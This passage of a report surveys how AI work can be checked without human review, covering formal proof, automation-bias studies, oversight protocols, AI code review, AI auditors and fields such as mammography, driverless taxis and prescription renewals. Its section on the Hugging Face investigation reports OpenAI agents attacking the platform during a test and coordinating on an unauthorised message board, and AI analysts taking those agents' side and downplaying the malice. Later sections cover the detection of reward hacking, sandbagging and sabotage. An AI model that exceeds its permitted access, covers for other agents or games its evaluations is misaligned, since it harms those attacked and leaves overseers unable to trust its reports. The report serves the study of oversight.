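Someone has to compare the paper with the code to find such differences. Bastounis and colleagues describe checking by hand as delicate and very time-consuming. They also asked GPT-6 Astra about both Navier–Stokes passages, and it described the mismatches after about three minutes each time. But they named the passage and told the model they suspected a problem, so the test doesn't show how many mismatches it would find without those hints.

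The researchers also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose is harder, in general, than deciding whether programs finish. Like Rice's theorem, this doesn't rule out success in particular cases, such as comparing one paper with one proof.

### What people still need to read

Once a proof has passed the four tests, having a person read every formal step would add little assurance that it is valid. Kernels can still have bugs, but checking the proof with several kernels is a better defence than asking someone to reread millions of lines. People still need to read the statement and its definitions, because Lean cannot check whether they express what mathematicians meant. They also need to read the paper's argument if they want to rely on its intermediate results.

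Another reason to read a proof is to understand it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results checked in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Mathematicians develop their intuition partly by trying to refute a claim and learning why they can't, and they get none of that practice from a certificate. This is a good reason for people to study important proofs, even if no one has to check them for errors. A theorem can be safe to use long before anyone understands why it is true. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI similarly called its October release "the beginning, not the completion".

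### Software and fields without exact definitions

The same approach works for software when people can write down exactly what a program should do. A sorting program, for example, must return the same items in order. Most software has no such complete description. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) deals with one example, CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Python's manual has little detail on unusual cases, so in practice CPython's behavior defines the language.

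Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, then had AI agents prove theorems about it. A function counted as finished only when a second agent had reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the whole project covered about 16% of CPython. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the program or corrupt its memory.

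The project shows that formal proof can be useful without an existing specification, but the guarantees are weaker than for a mathematical theorem. Lean checks the theorems about each copy, while only testing and AI review support the claim that the copy behaves like the original. A difference in an unusual case could go unnoticed if the tests miss the case and both agents misread it. Someone also has to decide which theorems are worth proving.

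In other fields, writing the specification may be the hardest part. A tax office could write its rules in Lean and prove that its software follows them, so no official would have to recheck the arithmetic. But if two lawyers disagree about whether a payment counts as income, whoever writes the Lean version has to choose one reading, and a proof would confirm only that the software applies that reading. When a doctor decides whether a treatment's benefits justify its risks, there may be no exact rule to write down.

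## Human reviewers and AI auditors at work

When no exact rule defines a right answer, a person usually checks the work by judgement. An automated check should do at least as well as the people it replaces, but it doesn't have to be perfect. A fair comparison must therefore measure how many mistakes people catch, especially when they have already seen the machine's answer.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, such as a false diagnosis, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

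The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures don't show how often radiologists err in practice, because the researchers invented the suggestions and a real product may be wrong less often.

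*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure for pathologists, who first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25%. Time pressure did not change this rate, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 560 assessments include those where the advice was right, so wrong advice must have misled pathologists more than 7% of the time.

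Motivation and effort also affect how well people check AI output. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their usual work. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

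### How many of a model's errors physicians caught

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw the answer and sources given by an AI assistant called CORA, and could then change their own answer. This raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

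The published counts also show how often the physicians and CORA were wrong on the same questions:

| Physician's first answer | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Wrong | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

If CORA's and the physicians' errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about 27 times. They were both wrong 44 times, an error correlation of about 0.15. That is well below the 0.33 to 0.49 between AI judges in the panel studies, although those judges did different tasks. A physician's separate opinion therefore contained information that CORA's answer did not.

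The physicians lost some of this advantage when they saw CORA's answer. They had been right on 48 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, but kept the right answer in only 31. In the other 44 cases, where both had been wrong, no physician ended up with the right answer. After seeing the advice, the physicians therefore missed two-thirds of CORA's errors.

Wrong advice was more persuasive when it seemed to have sources behind it. Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, so harder questions might explain part of the difference. *Trusting the Tool* lists deciding before seeing the AI's answer as a way to reduce over-reliance. These physicians decided first and still gave up many right answers.

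Comparing the first answers would preserve more of the physicians' contribution. If every disagreement went to a third reviewer, that person would see all 48 CORA errors that the physicians had avoided. But the reviewer would also see the 171 cases where CORA was right and the physician was wrong, and would have to decide who was right in each case.

CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, more often than the physicians who had its help. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), other medical trials published in 2025 and 2026 found that doctors using AI did better than doctors using conventional resources, but not reliably better than the AI alone.

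### Helping people judge a stronger model

Oversight protocols are procedures meant to help people judge models that know more than they do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested two simple protocols in *Confirmation Bias* and found no overall advantage for either.

In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually right. Before the conversation, half of them also read arguments the model had written for both answers.

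The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Those who read both arguments reached 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant overall. Reading both arguments did help when the model was wrong. Telling participants about a possible bonus for good questioning did not help.

Recchia and colleagues designed the test so that the model was wrong on exactly one of each person's four questions, or 192 questions in total. Participants reached the right answer on 72 of these, about 38%. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model itself argued for the right answer this time. In another 40, participants found contradictions in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both, so questioning exposed or corrected about a fifth of the model's 192 errors.

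In the second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online, and half of them also had a research guide written by GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Workplaces that treat a reviewer's research as proof of a careful check may have the same problem, because people can look for evidence and still give too much weight to whatever supports the answer they started with.

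In an earlier, more encouraging study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, longer conversations were associated with lower accuracy. They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't.

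Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and a model is right on 70% of both those questions and the others. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, the pair will be right on 20% plus 70% of the remaining 80%, or 76%. That is six points better than the model alone, even though the person has not found any flaws in its reasoning. With a model that is right 98% of the time, the same strategy gains only 0.4 points. The early success was therefore probably due in part to people knowing things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

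The models in these experiments are old, and Recchia and colleagues say that little can be concluded from their results about more elaborate protocols. Their comparison is still a useful standard. A protocol needs to give better results than simply accepting the model's answer, because doing better than an unaided person may only show that the model is more accurate than the person.

### When people and AI do better together

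Recchia and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Even if the AI is better overall, human review could therefore improve a system's results if the system can find the cases where people do better.

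*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared online workers and an AI fact-checker with web search on judging whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual people 75.1%, and the majority vote of several people 80.6%.

The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the human reviewers' majority vote was right 71.3%. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

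This worked because the people and the AI had difficulty with different sentences. The study's figures imply that the AI's error rate rose from about 8% on the sentences where it was confident to 40% on the others, while the people's rose only from about 18% to 29%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the low-confidence sentences. Showing the search results and selected quotations from websites worked best. When people saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence, they did worse than they did without help on the sentences the AI had judged wrongly. With the quotations alone, they improved where the AI was right and did no worse where it was wrong. A majority vote of people with this help raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

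Most of the remaining errors were on sentences that nobody looked at. By these figures, the AI misjudged about 236 sentences and was confident about roughly 125 of them. People never see those sentences under this system, so better human judgement would not correct these errors.

In a later round, when the workers had more practice, their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help. Dividing the sentences by confidence still worked, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%. An organisation that tested its review process once and left it unchanged could give its reviewers assistance that makes them less accurate.

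In a discussion of this work, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that human judgement will remain necessary for questions of value, because people are the source of information about what they value. A reader objected that a capable enough AI could predict what a committee of people would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. The researchers replied that someone would still have to check the predictions. That is a good reason to keep collecting human verdicts as labels, but not to have a person review every decision.

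### A model that reviews every code change

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reports that a model reviewed every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code. This reviewing model and the model that writes code were both part of Codex, OpenAI's coding system. Developers could still read the changes and decide what to do with the reviewing model's comments.

The reviewer can report every possible problem or only the few it is most confident about. Reporting every possible problem finds more bugs but also produces more false alarms, which developers may learn to ignore. OpenAI trained the reviewer to favour problems that developers would want fixed. Giving it access to all the code in a project, not only the changed lines, also improved its comments.

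More than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive. Trębacz describes several comments that seemed wrong at first but proved right after an hour of investigation. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to grade comments found it hard to judge those on code they did not maintain. Reactions from developers who know the code are therefore valuable evidence that the reviewer finds real problems.

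Developers' reactions don't measure how many bugs a reviewer missed, however. If two reviewers each make 100 comments and developers find 80 of each reviewer's comments useful, both have an approval rate of 80%, even if one missed five serious bugs and the other missed 500. OpenAI also tracks how often comments lead to a change and how often problems still get through, but it can count a missed problem only after someone discovers it. All field reports of this kind, including those about human reviewers, omit errors that nobody catches. To estimate how many there are, someone would have to examine a random sample of the changes that passed review.

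Using one model for both jobs makes such a sample more important, because the reviewer may share the writer's gaps in knowledge and favour its own work. Trębacz also acknowledges that the writing model could produce code that the reviewer tends to pass. Developers had already started to rely on the review, and some might treat its approval as evidence that code was safe to release. If they then read the code less carefully, the company would lose some of its human check without having decided to.

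### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluator METR and one a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research, give their account in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, an amount of text that Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares to 10,000 novels. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in computing.

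*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes METR's warning that it had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". METR found that one of the main models it used for the analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. That model had also played a minor part in the incident.

Albergotti describes a case in which one AI analyst reported an agent's malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. A second analyst, assigned to check the first, made the account less accurate by suggesting that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had "approval from the board". The board was an unauthorised message board used by the agents involved in the attack.

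Greenblatt, the investigator who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the AI analysts' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators checked the most important claims by hand and asked for evidence they could follow. These checks help catch false claims, but they can't reveal an event that no analyst mentions. The investigators received much more complete data on their last visit, and only then learned of several parts of the story that they now consider central.

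Nobody knows how many errors remain in the analysis, because nobody has read all the transcripts. The investigators had no strong reason to think the AI analysts would deliberately mislead them, but METR says its methods would not have been robust if the analysts had done so. Greenblatt thinks the difficulty of overseeing AI agents is growing faster than the help that better models provide.

Anthropic compared an AI auditor with a partly human audit in a case where the right answer was known. The test included three models that engaged in sabotage, and the AI auditor identified only one. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the AI had scored as most concerning, so the scores were useful for choosing which transcripts to read even though the AI's own conclusions were incomplete.

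### Detection rates and rare misbehaviour

Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on a larger collection of transcripts. METR had people label examples of misbehaviour by AI agents, and Hall and Thompson asked several models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, to find them. The models looked for *reward hacking* (cheating on a task to get a better score) and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly to hide an ability).

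The best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging when the threshold was set so that 5% of harmless transcripts triggered an alarm. These rates depend on the human labels, because transcripts were counted as harmless if people and models overlooked the same misbehaviour in them. Researchers also produced most of the sandbagging by instructing a model to do it, and spontaneous cases might be harder to detect.

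An 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate may sound good, but their practical value depends on how common misbehaviour is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain it. The auditor catches 80 of the 100 and raises false alarms on 5% of the other 99,900, or about 5,000. Only one alarm in 63 is real. The same auditor looks much better when misbehaviour is common:

| Bad transcripts in 100,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
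|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

The auditor is still useful in the last row because it cuts the number of transcripts people have to read from 100,000 to about 5,000. But reading those at ten minutes each would take about 850 hours, and the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were far too long to read in ten minutes. People who find nothing wrong in 62 of every 63 transcripts may also start to dismiss the alarms. *Trusting the Tool* notes that frequent false alarms often lead people to underuse an automated system.

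A second auditor could reduce the workload if people read only the transcripts that both auditors flag. If both auditors had the same detection and false alarm rates as before and their errors were independent, people would have about 250 false alarms to read, along with 64 of the 100 bad transcripts. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, people would have about 2,150 false alarms to read, almost nine times as many, along with 70 of the bad transcripts.

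Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not suitable when catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Such an estimate doesn't require knowing which flagged transcripts are actually bad. If an auditor that catches 80% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones flags 5.75% of all transcripts, the share that is bad must be (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 1%.

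This method also becomes unreliable when misbehaviour is rare. With 100 bad transcripts in 100,000 and a false alarm rate of 5%, the auditor would flag 5.075% of all transcripts. If the true false alarm rate were 4.9%, it would flag about 4.98%, and a team that still assumed 5% would calculate a negative number of bad transcripts. To estimate such a rare problem, the team would have to know the false alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, so people would have to label a very large number of harmless transcripts.

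## Fields where human review has been reduced or removed

In medicine and transport, organisations have already cut back human checks on work where mistakes can injure or kill. They went to different lengths:

| Field | What people did before | What AI does now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening in a Swedish trial | Two radiologists read every mammogram | Chooses which mammograms need a second reader and points out suspicious areas | One radiologist reads every mammogram, and two read the riskiest |
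| Diabetic eye screening in the US | An eye specialist examined the patient | Decides whether to refer the patient | Staff take the photographs, and specialists see referred patients |
| Driverless taxis in the US | An employee behind the wheel supervised the software | Does all the driving | Staff review safety before launch, and regulators investigate crashes |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | A clinician approved each renewal | Recommends renewals, and is meant to issue them alone later | Physicians approve the first renewals and take the cases that the AI hands over |

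### Breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

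A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI replaced the second reader on most of them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that this cut the reading workload by 44.2%. Removing the second reader from all mammograms would have cut it by 50%.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening, either before the next round or within two years of the last one. These cancers are useful labels because they come to light no matter who read the mammogram. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93. That is 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial aimed only to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

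Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms. This percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises if screening finds more cancers or if there are fewer interval cancers. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and those extra detections account for about two-thirds of the improvement. Some of them will have been dangerous cancers caught early, but others may never have caused symptoms, and two years of follow-up can't distinguish the two.

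The trial did not test AI without a radiologist. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared AI alone with two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI found 0.98 times as many cancers as the radiologists, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04. But radiologists read the same mammograms, so no woman's result depended on the AI alone.

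Software updates complicate the use of such evidence. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. This looks like an improvement, but it also changes which women get a second reader. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the mammograms that preceded interval cancers. Under the trial's rules, only one reader would have examined the rest.

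### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina before a person notices any change in vision, so people with diabetes need regular eye tests. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that screens for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes. The software then produces a referral to a specialist, a recommendation to test again in 12 months, or a notice that the photographs are not good enough.

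Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested software that detects diabetic retinopathy on 900 people at ten primary care sites. Graders at a separate reading centre supplied the labels, using more detailed images than the software had. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The researchers compared these rates with minimums set in advance (85% and 82.5%), not with physicians' results on the same test. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system.

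For many patients, the alternative to the software is no eye test. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 164 young people. Everyone offered the AI test completed it within six months, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination. If 100 people have the disease, a test that everyone takes and that catches 87% of cases will find 87 of them, while a perfect examination that only 22% attend will find about 22. A human check that most people never receive is therefore a weak baseline, although this comparison is rough because the 87% and 22% figures come from trials with different patients.

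### Driverless cars

Companies developing driverless cars usually begin with an employee behind the wheel who can take over. Waymo has removed that employee from its taxis in several US cities. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and compares its crashes with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its published differences imply these totals:

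| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its report, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), says that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, close to the company's own figure, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Those results cover only about 50 million miles and 64 Waymo crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

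The two analyses are not fully independent, because both rely on Waymo's mileage figures and on the crash reports that companies must file. However, they count crashes differently. IIHS discarded incidents too minor for a person to report, while Waymo raised its estimate of human injury crashes to allow for the roughly one-third that are never reported to the police.

Some features of the comparison favour Waymo. Average human drivers include people who are drunk or half asleep, so a careful, sober driver would be a harder standard to beat. Waymo's cars also use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which leaves nobody inside to injure. But the lack of passengers can't explain why injury crashes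 involving pedestrians fell by 93%. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people in these places is therefore strong. There have been only about three serious crashes, so it's too early to say much about deaths alone.

Continued monitoring is weaker than these totals suggest. US companies must report crashes, but not how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS considers the federal system inadequate for tracking a large expansion.

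IIHS also warns about cars that drive themselves but need a person ready to take over. Supervision is monotonous, attention fades, and many drivers trust the technology too much. Partly removing the human check may be more dangerous than either having a person drive or using a system that needs no supervision.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines. The patient pays $4 and answers questions about their health, and the system looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database. It can renew a prescription for up to 90 days, but cannot start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug.

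The plan reduces physician review in stages. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), written by a physician, Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then acts alone, except when its own rules call for a clinician. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, adds that physicians will check a random sample of about 10% of later renewals. Healthesystems instead describes the first stage as 250 patients in total, which would average about 1.3 patients for each of the 190 medicines.

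Doctronic's AI was not yet renewing prescriptions autonomously in the period covered by Utah's early updates. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that a clinician still had to authorise every request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which covers the first five months, also says doctors were still involved. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Nonalgorithmic cites data for January to September in which the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Two reviewing physicians both disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 of the renewals they examined.

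These results are a weak basis for removing the physicians. Agreement with a physician doesn't show that patients did well, and Doctronic's own doctors made the early judgments. The policy office had received no reports of serious safety incidents after three months, but a patient who stops responding to a drug may not connect the problem with a renewal, and so may not report it. Utah has since begun a separate review by ten volunteer clinicians, which should give better evidence than the company's figures.

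Doctors and AI could also agree because they lack the same information. Some of the medicines require blood tests for safe use, but Nonalgorithmic cites an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* which notes that public materials do not show that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. The article states, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The system's decision whether to call a clinician is a form of self-verification, and it fails when the reason to call one is in information the system lacks.

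Utah defends its AI prescription program by arguing that ordinary renewals are imperfect too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of requiring access to health records against the information clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. This is the right comparison, but it needs data on how often those clinicians make mistakes. The state's medical licensing board was not persuaded and asked for the program to be halted, but the state refused, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The agreement runs for 12 months.

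### What made it possible to remove a check

In each field, the AI has a narrow task, such as scoring mammograms or driving on certain streets, so researchers can estimate an error rate that applies to the next case. A general-purpose assistant that writes contracts and reviews drug trials has no single error rate that applies to its next task.

People can also discover many of the errors without relying on the AI. Missed cancers appear later, cars crash, and graders with better images can identify retinal disease. Researchers can then compare the AI's results with people's. The Swedish trial made the best comparison because it randomly assigned which women had the AI. The case for the eye system is based partly on how few patients see a specialist, and Utah still has no measured human error rate for comparison.

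In three of these fields, a later check may also catch an error. Women return for further mammograms, patients tested by the eye system are advised to have another test after a year, and a renewal lasts at most 90 days. A missed cancer can still do harm, but repeat checks limit how long one wrong result stands. A later check can't undo a driverless car's error, which is one reason to require a much longer track record for driverless cars.

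None of these organisations replaced a reviewer with a second AI that approves each output. For driverless cars and eye tests, nobody checks each decision before it takes effect. Their operators rely instead on a measured error rate, which stays valid only while someone keeps measuring, because new software, new patients or a new city can change it.

Mistakes also become harder to monitor when human review is reduced. When two radiologists read every mammogram, their disagreements reveal some mistakes immediately, but with one reader, more mistakes may be discovered only as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Utah's random sample would still reveal some mistakes, provided that the physicians have enough of the patient's history to recognise a bad renewal.

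### What European law requires

The law may not allow an organisation to remove human review, even when its automated system performs well. Since 25 May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision, such as a loan refusal, that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

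The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or has the person's explicit consent. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions that use health data face stricter limits and generally need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

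Adding a person who approves everything does not avoid Article 22. Regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

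Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and medicine. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. Its strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

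The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on those dates in May 2026. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

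### Who answers for the decision

Some people would keep a human decision-maker even if the check never missed an error. A paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argues that when a physician wrongly renews a medicine, responsibility runs through a named, licensed clinician, a licensing board and an insurer. When the AI system in Utah does so, responsibility runs through the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and a patient who accepted the terms of service. A patient could have a valid complaint that nobody is clearly obliged to answer.

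Even a perfect check would not remove the need for human review, because it would show only that the work met its specification. A borrower may accept that a bank applied its lending rule correctly and still object that the rule is unfair. Someone with the power to change the rule has to hear that objection. People who can lose a licence or a job also have an incentive to be careful, which a program lacks.

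The opposing argument is that a reviewer who cannot judge the output provides only the appearance of responsibility. *The oversight paradox* argues that oversight "becomes a signature" when the overseer can no longer do the work unaided. The essay describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them and loses the skill to notice a strategic omission. Such a lawyer may even make matters worse by taking the blame for a system they could not realistically have corrected, becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

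This objection undermines the case for a token reviewer, but not the case for holding someone responsible for the decision. A company or official can be responsible for a system without approving each output, just as an airline is responsible for flights that its managers never see. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring its system and preserves patients' right to seek legal remedies. Abràmoff has also argued that companies selling autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for their performance.

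Formal responsibility may be hard to enforce, however. Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but that its terms of service cap damages, require individual arbitration and disclaim any physician–patient relationship. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the law professor Michelle Mello says that courts have not yet worked out who is liable in such cases. If companies can limit what they owe for wrong autonomous decisions, removing the physician moves part of the cost of errors to patients.

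Accountability therefore justifies having a named party that keeps records, pays for harm and can stop the system, along with a way for people to appeal. It does not by itself justify having a person approve every case. But an appeal is useful only if the person hearing it can judge the case afresh, and that skill fades without practice. *The oversight paradox* recommends regular work without the AI, as pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. The Swedish radiologists still get practice because they read every mammogram, although the AI's marks may guide where they look. A clinic that sends every routine eye test or renewal to a machine would have to set aside cases for staff to practice on, and would lose some of the savings.

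## How much evidence would justify removing human review

Before an organisation removes human review of an AI system's work, it needs to know how many mistakes its automatic check misses. Another AI model may miss the same mistakes, so someone has to compare the check's results with human judgments or later outcomes.

### How many labels an AI judge can save

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators often combine a few of them with many verdicts from an AI judge. Suppose a judge approves 90% of 100,000 outputs. People label 500 of the 100,000, and in this sample the judge's approval rate is 6 percentage points higher than the share of outputs that are correct. Subtracting 6 points from 90% gives an adjusted estimate of 84% for all the outputs.

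This removes the judge's average bias, but the correction is only as precise as 500 labels allow. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show that no unbiased method can make one label worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. They also prove that ρ² is at most 1/2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In that case, no correction method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half, even if the judge grades unlimited outputs.

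The saving is often smaller. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. By the same formula, the number of labels that would do the work of 1,000 depends on how the judge errs:

| The judge's errors | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| It rejects one in nine right outputs and accepts no wrong ones | about 560 |
| It rejects right outputs and accepts wrong ones equally often | about 800 |
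| It accepts everything | 1,000 |

A judge's high rate of agreement with human labels is therefore weak evidence that it can replace many of them. Dorner and colleagues measured how many human labels a judge could replace on exam questions and on comparisons of chatbot replies. With yes-or-no verdicts, it could replace fewer than half, except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

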